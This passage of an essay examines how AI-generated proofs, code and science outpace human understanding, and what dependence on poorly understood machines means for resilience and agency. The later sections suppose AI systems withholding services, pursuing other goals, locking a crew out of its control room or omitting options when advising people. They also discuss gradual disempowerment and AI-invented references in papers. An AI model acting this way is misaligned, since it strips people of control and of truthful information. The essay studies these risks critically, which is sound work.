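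The dispute over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem was an early sign of the problem. In his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the dispute had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought it showed that mathematicians wanted to understand a proof as well as know that its conclusion was true. He wrote that what mathematicians produce "is human understanding", a line that Collas (2026) quotes in an essay on AI.

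William Thurston saw that solving a field's problems quickly, without passing on the understanding behind the proofs, can drive other people out of it. Early in his career he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject within a few years, although plenty remained to be done. He came to think that his papers had given them results but not his way of thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching the background, and many people joined him.

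Mathematicians drew up the Leiden Declaration on AI in less than a year, which Collas considers fast for a conservative profession. Heidari and Mohseni say it bases its norms on the value of understanding. According to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, it recommends that individual researchers disclose the tools they use, take responsibility for correctness, credit earlier work properly and support reviewing. The mathematicians also feared that technology companies might favour results that suit automated methods over more important ones. The declaration does not bind those companies, which produced the largest proofs of 2026.

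### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) counts 722, covering 372 groups of related problems. news.at's *Mathematik und KI* reports that Lean had checked about 42% of the main results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, and by mid-October it had corrected 12 others, according to *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026).

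For the remaining results, somebody had to read the arguments to check whether they were right. This was hard work, and some manuscripts run to nearly 200 pages. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* notes that OpenAI described the collection as raw research data, not polished papers. The number theorist Frank Calegari found some outstanding ideas in it, but thought the papers were badly written and gave too little credit to earlier work.

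Even a successful computer check can mislead people who want to understand a proof. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that four weeks later a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but anyone who studied the paper to learn how the verified proof worked was studying a different argument.

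Xie searched the October manuscripts for ideas that people could use elsewhere. Xie surveyed 38 of the 372 groups, chosen because their problems were famous, and found useful smaller tools but no new foundational theory as broad as the major theories of modern mathematics. For example, Xie took a lemma from a proof about circuits with three layers of logic gates and used it to obtain a result for circuits with any fixed number of layers. Extending a machine's method to a new problem is good evidence of understanding. But an AI did the first reading of each proof and the first comparison with earlier work, so Xie's catalogue partly reflects what one machine extracted from another's output.

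### How fast can anyone multiply matrices?

Specialists understood one result from the release very quickly. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns by the school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. He applied this method to blocks within larger matrices, which lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Researchers reached 2.3755 in 1990 and improved only the third decimal place over the next three decades. OpenAI's model lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25.

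Less than three weeks later, three mathematicians at the University of Amsterdam had explained the proof and extended it in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026). OpenAI had proved the result for complex numbers, and they proved it for every number system that algebraists call a field. They also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients could give an exponent below 9/4. In November, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) published a simpler variant in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*.

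The original proof showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) constructed one by 30 October, starting from a trick in OpenAI's proof that needs only school algebra. Suppose you want to multiply a polynomial A by each of the polynomials P₁, P₂, and so on to P₍c+1₎. You multiply A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, instead of doing c + 1 multiplications. You then shift each answer one power of z further than the last and add them all up. The middle terms cancel, leaving AP₁ at one end and a copy of the last product at the other. You can read off AP₁ and use it to work out the other products one by one. If c is large enough, the gap between the two ends also has room for part of another product. This gives c + 2 useful results from c multiplications, though the polynomials are slightly longer.

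By repeating the trick, Pass can reach any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, already below the 2.371 that people had reached before. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. The method is useless in practice because its fixed overhead is enormous, but a reader can now see where the number comes from.

Li (2026) explains in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* why researchers had been stuck. In the 1980s Strassen studied an object that looked as if it could be rearranged into one large matrix multiplication. The rearrangement failed because the same index acted as a row number in one half and a column number in the other. Researchers spent more than thirty years working around this obstacle. Li shows that OpenAI's proof contains a way to remove it, with an overhead that becomes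 negligible for very large matrices. Applied once to Strassen's original object, this method gives an exponent of 2.322, lower than any achieved by the earlier researchers.

This is understanding in Heidari and Mohseni's full sense, since people can explain the proof, identify its limits and use its ideas. But conditions were favourable, because the proof drew on a theory that Strassen had developed in the 1980s, and the people who explained the proof already knew that theory well.

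On 24 November, OpenAI published its model's argument that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. Many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2. The paper is 111 pages long, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*. In outline, it argues that faster matrix multiplication would make it too easy to check whether lists contain duplicates. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that Lean has checked only a narrower version, for methods that never divide. Specialists therefore still have to read the full argument to confirm it.

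Two computer scientists, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT, noticed that one step toward OpenAI's result about matrices would, if correct, be a major theorem in its own right. It would show that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the length of the list. Researchers had been looking for a result of this kind since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not announced it, and that Zamir told reporters it was unclear whether anyone at the company had noticed its importance. Lean has not fully checked the step, so other specialists still have to reconstruct and verify it. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Zamir thinks it may matter more than the result about matrices.

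The result had therefore been public for up to ten days while perhaps no human knew of it. A proof checker could not have alerted anyone to it. Zamir and Williams found it because they read a long and difficult paper and knew which open questions mattered. If specialists like them stopped reading, or nobody trained their successors, important results could accumulate without people knowing about them.

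### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of exactly 1/2. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's October release included a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that none of them has a real part above 7/8.

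Mathematicians recognised much of that proof. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said it used many ideas people had toyed with but never put together. kwnorton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, reports that Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, had concluded by 22 October that a second version with a weaker bound was correct. By the end of that month, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) had strengthened the 7/8 bound. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) reached a much weaker bound, 599/600, by a different route. Its author supplied the idea, an OpenAI model wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it.

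Other people used the result without trying to understand it. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) explicitly assumes the 7/8 bound and notes that nobody had examined its proof for the purpose. This is honest, but if the habit spread, mathematicians could build several layers of work on a theorem none of them could explain.

The full Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on it for about six weeks with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as Riemann meant it and relies on no unproven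 assumptions (*An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

Understanding it will take far longer. Alpöge chose the approach, starting from a simpler problem he already understood, and Claude then worked out key parts that he could not yet explain. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* quotes his warning that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that his attempt at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it would take about 34 years at twenty pages a day.

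People do understand part of the proof, though. In his announcement, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument that settles a similar but easier problem, and identifies a crucial choice Claude made in adapting it. Heidari and Mohseni had worried about AI proofs with no strategy that any person understood. Here, a person understood the opening strategy but lost track of it near the end. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify the argument massively.

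Some mathematicians were unhappy with this order of events. Almost everyone already believed the hypothesis, and James Maynard of Oxford said they had really wanted to know why it was true. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reported that experts were still trying to make sense of the proof in early December, but two weeks is very little time for an argument of this size.

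Mathematicians may instead learn why the hypothesis is true from a person's proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof of some 900 pages, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His approach is completely different from the machine's. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a report in which Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, calls the proof credible and without major gaps. Masullo says it is not ready for publication. If he finishes it, mathematicians may have less reason to study the machine's proof.

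### Will people go on explaining?

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed it with Ramamohan Paturi about 25 years earlier, spoke about the result in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). He expects AI to take over most of the solving and leave researchers to verify and explain the solutions, but perhaps only until next year. He would have preferred a person to have found the disproof, because the thinking that leads to a solution is often worth more than the solution.

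If machines explain their proofs, people who read the explanations could understand more mathematics than they do now. But they would get less practice at finding explanations themselves, which is the skill they would need if the machines were unavailable. People also need access to the proofs. In late October, OpenAI was withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists examined it. Other specialists could not learn from it or check it for mistakes.

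Calegari thinks people exaggerate the danger that AI will hollow out whole fields. He argues that solving a central problem marks the edge of what is known and does not finish a subject, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry. But he also gives an example that supports the worry. Mathematicians announced the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, in the 1980s and completed it about two decades later. Interest in the area then declined, although rich questions remained open. In that case and in Thurston's, people moved on once somebody had solved the famous problems. They did not find the mathematics too hard to understand.

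In mathematics, human understanding has so far lagged behind AI results but has not disappeared. The lag was less than three weeks for the first result about matrices and is still unknown for the Riemann hypothesis. There is no evidence yet on whether mathematicians are losing the ability to do such work themselves, and a few months would be too short to detect a decline.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

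People may also be able to learn ideas that a machine discovered and never put into words. Schut and colleagues tested this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas. They kept an idea only if another AI system could learn it from examples and if it contained something missing from human games.

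Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving ideas. They studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and afterwards tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the second set.

This is encouraging because even the best players in the world could learn something from the machine's examples. But the study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so a player could succeed without being able to explain why the move was good. The grandmasters had also played chess all their lives, so the result gives little evidence about what beginners could learn in a society that had given up the game.

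### Laboratory science

Laboratory scientists have nothing comparable to the proof checker Lean. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof checker responds within seconds, while calculating whether a new material would be stable takes hours and gives only an approximate answer. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result. This slows machines down and keeps people involved.

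Laboratory researchers also have tacit knowledge that published papers leave out. Besides unreported failed attempts, Bisht and colleagues point in a May 2026 paper to experienced researchers' ability to recognise a result that looks too clean, or a curve with the wrong shape, without being able to explain fully how they do it. In battery research, some measurements of how well a material conducts ions reflect the shape of the sample more than the material itself. An AI trained only on the papers learns their conclusions but not the doubts researchers have about them.

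Scientists who use AI may also be studying a narrower range of questions. Bisht and colleagues report that a 2026 study in Nature by Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively, and with 22% less engagement between scientists. As in the model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, a choice that benefits each researcher may harm the community's collective knowledge.

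The study was observational, so scientists who adopt AI may already have been more productive, or may work in fields that already had plenty of data. A reduction of less than 5% is also small. The fall in engagement could matter more, because collective understanding depends on people questioning one another's work. Bisht and colleagues found a similar narrowing among AI models. They asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and got much the same ones.

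Critical assessment is under the most visible strain in research on AI itself. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (Salatino, Scherp and colleagues, 2026) deliberately exaggerates the risks it describes, but it also gives figures. One large conference received more than 33,000 abstracts for 2026. At another, AI may have written 21% of the reviews. Readers found AI-invented references in more than 50 papers accepted by a third conference. The field was already growing fast, so AI tools are only part of the cause, but the figures fit Heidari and Mohseni's expectation that people lose the ability to check claims before they lose the ability to follow them.

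Most laboratory scientists can probably still explain their own work. The evidence suggests that they now study a slightly narrower range of questions and check work less well, not that they have generally lost understanding.

### Code that nobody wrote by hand

Alpöge's proof is also an enormous computer program, and he admitted that the code "is full of garbage" although it passes every check. For a proof this hardly matters, because nobody has to change a theorem once it is proved. But most software needs constant updates as its users' needs and the systems around it change. Programmers who don't understand the code have to rely on the AI to make those updates, and on tests that cover only some of the situations that may arise.

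In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, publishing the results that December. Most said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude. Some engineers had used AI to start working on kinds of software they knew little about. Others feared losing the skills they needed to judge Claude's code, or found it harder to take the time to learn when results came so easily. These are self-reports, and Claude has taken over much more of the company's programming since then. Programmers who learned a new library with AI scored lower on a quiz than those who learned it without AI, which suggests that the worry about losing skills is reasonable.

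A small community of hobbyists who reverse-engineer video games has already broken up. They reconstruct human-readable source code from the finished program, which used to take a team of volunteers years for a single game. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that hobbyists were now using AI for this work, and that the website decomp.dev was closing because, its operators said, AI had broken the community side of it. The task suits AI because a computer can automatically compare the rebuilt program with the original.

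As a result, people can probably read the code of more old games than before, but beginners have one fewer place to learn the craft from experts. Explicit knowledge can grow while the community that passes on tacit knowledge shrinks. The closure of one hobby site is weak evidence about software as a whole, and some of its members may have moved elsewhere. Across the profession, AI has almost certainly increased the amount of code that nobody understands, though no one has measured by how much.

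### The AI systems themselves

People have never fully understood the machines that now do this work. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* explains that developers grow a neural network through training rather than designing it part by part, so they know that it works but not quite how. The essay compares this with steam engines, which people used long before thermodynamics explained them.

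Researchers have made some progress in understanding how AI models work. In October 2026, the researcher Nick Cammarata argued that neural networks may be much easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. But in December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the company's team would concentrate on work that could improve safety within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

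Physicists had decades to study steam engines that changed fairly slowly, but AI companies replace their models every few months. If machines eventually produce most explanations in mathematics, science and programming, people will need to judge those explanations without fully understanding the machines.

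## What ignorance of vital systems would mean for dependence, resilience and agency

If people came to rely on machines they did not understand, the consequences would depend on how the machines behaved. The machines might stop working, or make mistakes that nobody could detect. They or their owners might withhold their services or pursue other goals. Or the machines might keep working well for ever. Human knowledge would be useful for a different reason in each case, and different people would need it.

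### Two thought experiments

No society has been in this position, so this section uses two imaginary examples. They help show how the cases differ but are not evidence that any of them will happen.

One hypothetical case is a ship carrying 1,000 people to a star ten light years away. At 5% of the speed of light, the trip takes 200 years. Machines designed the ship and run its reactor, air, water and farms. A call for help sent from the halfway point would take five years to reach Earth. A rescue ship four times as fast would then need another 35 years to catch up, so the people aboard would have to survive alone for 40 years.

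The other is a country where ten million older people stay alive because of a treatment that machines design for each patient and adjust every month. Doctors have verified that it works, but nobody can explain how. Without it, most of these patients would die within six months.

### If the machines stop

People would most urgently need practical skills. They would have to run the air, water and power systems by hand, then repair them, and eventually make new parts. The biologist Kevin Esvelt makes a similar distinction for pandemics in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews. He says society immediately needs the workers who deliver food, water, power and law enforcement, but can wait a little longer for those who repair their equipment or produce their supplies.

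In the same collection, David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, quotes a rule of thumb that lack of air kills people in three minutes, exposure in three hours, thirst in three days and hunger in three weeks. But most systems have some reserve. A person breathes out roughly half a cubic metre of carbon dioxide a day, so if the ship held 1,000 cubic metres of air per person, the gas would take about 60 days to reach 3%, a harmful level. A trained technician could repair an air scrubber in that time, but someone who has never seen inside one probably could not.

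On Earth, people could still breathe, but they might soon go hungry. Denkenberger estimates that losing electricity and industry would cut farm production roughly in half, because farms depend on artificial fertiliser, pesticides, tractors and irrigation.

The patients would be in a worse position. Chemists can make a drug from a recipe without knowing why it works, but this treatment changes every month, so they would also need the method for adjusting it. The stock would last six months and the patients would survive another six without it, which would give the chemists a year to work it out. The most useful people might be doctors who still knew the older, less effective treatments.

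### A test of resilience

A society is resilient in this sense if people can relearn what they need before their supplies run out and unattended systems break down. Resilience has to be assessed separately for each vital system, because plenty of spare water pumps will not help a crew that has run out of air filters.

Suppose the ship has enough spare electronic controllers to keep its water system running for five years. To make more, the crew must relearn materials chemistry, chip-making and control engineering. Each takes ten years and depends on results from the one before, so the crew run out of controllers 25 years before they can make more. The table shows how this gap changes if good records survive, or if a backup AI survives that can teach but cannot run the ship. The numbers are illustrative.

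| What survives | How people relearn | Time needed | Parts last | Enough time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General education only | One speciality after another, 10 years each | 30 years | 5 years | No |
| Good records | One after another, 6 years each | 18 years | 5 years | No |
| Good records that let three teams start at once | All together, 6 years each | 6 years | 5 years | No |
| The same records, with half the equipment switched off to save parts | All together, 6 years each | 6 years | 10 years | Yes |
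| A backup AI that teaches | All together, 4 years each | 4 years | 5 years | Yes |

Records help most if they let people learn several specialities at once. Rationing can matter as much as faster learning. But keeping some skills alive may not be enough. If the crew had kept up chemistry and control engineering but not chip-making, they would still need ten years without records and still run out of controllers.

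A crew of 1,000 would also be too small to practise every trade that keeps the ship going, however well educated they were. In the 80,000 Hours collection, the writer Zach Weinersmith says that a Mars settlement would probably need about a million people, and perhaps far more, to survive without Earth. The lowest estimate he found was 100,000, and it assumed big advances in robotics. The crew would have to learn the systems whose failure would kill them soonest and rely on stores or machines for the rest.

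If a backup AI could run the ship alone, people would not need to relearn anything, as long as the backup survived whatever stopped the main one. Suppose each machine has a 1% chance of failing in any decade, and a working machine can rebuild a failed one before the next decade begins. Over the whole voyage, a single machine would have an 18% chance of failing at least once, while the chance of two independent machines failing in the same decade would be only 0.2%. If one failure in ten came from a flaw they shared, that chance would rise to about 2%. As Jeannot pointed out, AI systems built on the same models tend to have the same blind spots. Trained people are a useful backup partly because a software flaw cannot disable them.

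### What research on collapse suggests about recovery

Researchers have studied whether people could rebuild after a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. A video from the channel A Happier World, summarising a chapter of the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, defines the collapse of civilisation as losing the ability to create most industrial and later technology. By this definition, a society that had delegated all its technical work would collapse as soon as the machines stopped, even if nobody had died yet.

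According to the summary, survivors would probably industrialise again even if 99% of people died, though this could take centuries. The remaining 80 million would have many buildings, tools and machines to use or copy, and some would probably be engineers or organic chemists. They would struggle to industrialise if people had already burned the easily accessible coal.

Luisa Rodriguez estimated that recovery from a hunter-gatherer level would take between 100 and 3,700 years in her best case. The estimate comes from a draft from 2019 and 2020, which she later published with a warning that parts were probably wrong. She counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, of which about 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. She expects survivors to learn basic medicine, farming and science from books, but doubts that books could teach much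 of the tacit knowledge of doctors and scientists. She told 80,000 Hours that the most valuable knowledge is usually the most widespread. For example, survivors could manage better without brain surgeons than without general practitioners, who are more common.

Lewis Dartnell, who supervised Rodriguez's research and wrote a book about rebuilding civilisation, adds that people can skip centuries of trial and error if somebody tells them what to try. He made glass from beach sand, seashells and soda ash in a weekend. He argues that the Romans could have made lenses and built a microscope if they had known there was something to look for. Haydn Belfield, commenting on the summary of MacAskill's chapter, also thought an unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though he could not rule it out. He worried more that worse political and ethical systems might dominate the recovered world.

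Some of these reasons for optimism depend on people having had the knowledge before the disaster. A pandemic that killed 99% of people would probably leave about 1% of chemists, whereas delegating chemistry to machines could leave none in a population of eight billion. Knowledge that used to be widespread could also be lost if machines had taken over the work of general practitioners as well as brain surgeons.

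Libraries would still help, because people could use books written for human readers in the 2020s to rebuild something like today's power stations and medicine. But machines might not have recorded later discoveries in a form that people could follow, and studying the machines' products might not reveal much either. Rodriguez herself notes that people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete and did not recover it until 1824, although Roman concrete buildings were still standing. A computer chip designed by machines would be far harder to copy than Roman concrete.

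In other ways, a society that lost only its machines would be much better off than the survivors of a nuclear war. It would still have its whole population, its cities and its institutions, and Rodriguez expects surviving institutions and values to speed up recovery more than anything else. If most people got through the first hungry years, they might regain the technology of the 2020s within a few generations. That would be too late for the ten million patients, and it would not help the ship's crew, who have no rivers, wild plants or firewood to live on while they study.

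### If the machines make mistakes that nobody can detect

A machine can make a serious mistake and keep running smoothly, so people need to be able to check its results. This can be much easier than doing its work. If the ship's course were wrong by a thousandth of a degree, it would miss the star by about eleven times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. By the halfway point, somebody with a good telescope and a catalogue of star positions could detect the error without knowing anything about the engines. Only a few of the crew would need this skill, but they would have to use it early enough for the ship to correct its course.

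Mistakes in medicine can be harder to find. Suppose a new version of the treatment raised the yearly death rate among patients from 2% to 2.2%. In a country with ten million patients, this would cause 20,000 extra deaths a year. But a doctor with 500 patients would see about 11 deaths instead of 10 and suspect nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a year, researchers would have to randomly assign about 80,000 patients to each version.

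The country could do this with a few hundred statisticians and doctors, even if none of them could explain the treatment. They would need their own records of who had died, since checking a machine's results against the machine's own records would prove little. A trial of this size would be impossible on the ship, where a crew of 1,000 could detect only very large effects. To find a subtle error, the crew would have to understand how the treatment worked and reason about what might go wrong. Small communities therefore need explanations more than large ones do, although they have fewer people to learn them.

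*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how companies could lose the ability to notice and correct mistakes. Managers see that AI keeps output high and conclude that it has replaced their employees' abilities as well as their work. They then hire and train fewer people, and the company may maintain its output while losing its ability to recover from an unfamiliar failure. Rohde bases this theory on other people's research, mostly about software, and does not measure how often this happens. The theory fits the case of the Finnish accountants, whose program produced acceptable reports for years while they forgot how to calculate depreciation.

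### If the machines or their owners withhold their services

Human knowledge also affects how well people can bargain. If the owner of the treatment tripled its price, patients with six months to live could not wait ten years for a competitor. If independent chemists could copy it within six months, the owner would have to be more careful about raising the price. Likewise, whoever controls the ship's air supply can threaten everyone else aboard, but the crew can refuse a demand if they can replace that supply before their stores run out.

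The people with this knowledge would have to be independent of the owner, and they would need it before a dispute began, because the owner could choose when to start one. They would also need equipment and materials, since a chemist could not challenge a monopoly without a laboratory. If the machines themselves were pursuing other goals, knowledge might make little difference, because machines that could run a whole ship could probably also stop the crew from taking over.

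People could also lose their bargaining power slowly, without any threat or dispute. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Voters and consumers can influence them deliberately, but companies also need workers, governments need taxpayers, and rulers need soldiers and police who might refuse an order. If AI did all this work, institutions would have less reason to look after people, even if no machine tried to seize power.

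Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue. Those states' governments depend less on taxes from citizens, so citizens have less influence over them. If most of a government's income came from AI companies, it might similarly neglect its citizens' education and rights.

Trying to solve the problem in one area could make it worse in another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and give everybody an income, but people would depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the most extreme version of the economic scenario, they compare people to farmed cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

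*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from human values even before machines work on their own. People working with AI might outcompete people working without it, and the drift could follow if the AI led its users to produce work that did not reflect those values.

### Critics of gradual disempowerment

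Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, that the convincing versions of this scenario either involve misaligned AI (AI that does not do what people want) or leave a small group of people in charge. Even if nobody earned wages, the people who owned the companies and machines would receive the income. Government leaders and heads of AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

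This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power. It is little comfort to most people, who would lose their influence even if a few others kept theirs. Davidson agrees that this is a serious risk. Formal authority might also give its holders little real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the king has very little say in how much they collect or how the government spends it.

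Davidson also expects people to respond to the problem as it develops, since it would be gradual and they would have powerful AI to help. That is plausible for laws and taxes, which a parliament can change in a year, but less so for technical skills. A country that noticed its dependence only after its last engineers had retired might need decades to train replacements, and would have to rely on the machines in the meantime.

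Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind show a society sliding toward disaster without serious opposition. They describe developments that reinforce the loss of influence, but hardly any that would slow it. Jedlička points out that people interpret new technologies, form movements and resist, so the path could branch or reverse. British history supports this, since kings lost their power over centuries that included a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

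However, resistance may fail. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest, and that a state with automated police and soldiers would not need to fear them changing sides. If this is right, people would have the best chance of resisting early, while institutions still needed their work. Engineers who run a power grid can pressure a government by striking, but only if nothing else can run the grid. People who studied power engineering as a hobby would have the knowledge but not this leverage, unless they could also get access to the grid and keep it running.

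### Losing understanding and losing control

People can lose their understanding of a technology without losing control of it. Most airline passengers could not explain a jet engine, but they can choose where to fly. The ship's crew might similarly vote to change course and have the machines carry out the decision, even if nobody on board understood the reactor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows for this by focusing on whether people keep control of the things they care about, instead of whether they directly control AI. In the LessWrong discussion *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter argues that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down, would solve the problem.

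People can also understand a technology perfectly and have no control over it. An electrician in prison may know exactly how the electric locks work. A crew of excellent engineers would be in much the same position if the machines had locked them out of the control room.

Agency depends more directly on control than on understanding. A patient who can refuse a treatment, change doctors or vote for different health laws has some agency without knowing any biochemistry. But ignorance can make these choices empty. If machines describe three possible courses to a ship's crew and leave out a fourth, the crew may vote freely and still not get the course they would have chosen. Machines that accept human correction do not fully solve this, because people can correct a mistake only after they recognise it.

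Dependence puts people's agency at risk, but they can depend on something without losing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, a society that could relearn its technology in thirty years, and had supplies for forty, would not be permanently disempowered even if machines currently ran everything. Understanding the machines would not prevent permanent disempowerment if people could never regain control of them.

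### If the machines work well for ever

If the machines never failed and always served people well, nobody's life would depend on human knowledge, and people could learn it without a deadline. But people could not be sure of this, because machines that will fail next year may look exactly like machines that never will. A small risk also adds up over time. If the machines had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing beyond repair in any year, the chance of such a failure would be 2% during the 200-year voyage and 63% over 10,000 years. That risk is a reason to keep some knowledge as insurance, whether or not anyone enjoys having it.

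Even if people were certain the machines would never fail, they might still want to understand their world. In his book *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a similar future, in which no practical task requires human effort. According to a 2024 review, also called *Deep Utopia*, he argues that the end of work need not be a loss. Hardly anyone pities retired people for not having jobs, or thinks children miss out by not working in factories. Someone in 1800 might have found it hard to imagine so many people living without working.

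Agatonović (2025) points out that work has traditionally been one way people develop and express themselves. This seems true of a surgeon or a violin maker, but much less true of someone who checks boilers for forty years. Many people would be glad to give up dull or dangerous technical work if they had enough to live on.

Bostrom's examples are better evidence about work than about understanding, because neither shows that people would be just as well off if nobody understood how anything worked. Children who do not work in factories spend much of their time learning instead. Retired engineers still know what they learned, and they live among younger people who know it too.

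Nearly everyone already lives without understanding most of the technology they use. A nurse who never knew how a turbine works would probably not notice when the last turbine designer retired. If understanding is valuable mainly to the person who has it, the loss would fall on the fairly small number of people who would have enjoyed that work. The loss would be much greater if humanity's shared understanding is valuable in itself, but that view is more convincing for knowledge of how the universe began than for knowledge of how to maintain a sewage plant.

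Machines that worked well could also teach anyone who wanted to learn. In an interview with Bostrom, Johnathan Bi remarked that he would still need to sit down and read Bostrom's work to understand it. Bostrom said that to transfer a skill directly into a brain, a machine would have to read the connections between brain cells, work out what they encoded, and change them without damaging what was already there. Until that is possible, people will have to do the learning themselves, which might make it one of the more satisfying ways to spend time in a world without work.

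In this case, losing technical drudgery would probably benefit most people. But it would be a loss if people who wanted to learn no longer could, either because the machines could not explain themselves or because nobody had enough basic education to begin.

People might also stop asking whether they could live differently. In *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, a chapter of experts' opinion essays from Imagining the Digital Future, the entrepreneur Rosalie Day writes that future generations may accept displacement by AI as their lot in life. The futurist Jamais Cascio argues in the same chapter that resilience depends on knowing how things work and how they might fail, though he expects people to be better off with advanced machine minds later this century. The editors chose these essays because they dealt with complacency, so they do not show what most experts think.

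The ship's crew might be healthy, comfortable and on course for a star their great-grandparents chose, and they could be happy without understanding the reactor. But to decide for themselves whether to go on, they would need to know which other destinations the ship could reach and what they would have to give up to reach each one. They would also need machines that gave them truthful information and carried out their decision.

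## Ways to keep or rebuild human knowledge

Some organisations already pay people to maintain skills they rarely or never need in ordinary times. These programmes give some idea of what it takes to preserve knowledge that machines have made unnecessary, although few of the organisations have tested whether the skills survived.

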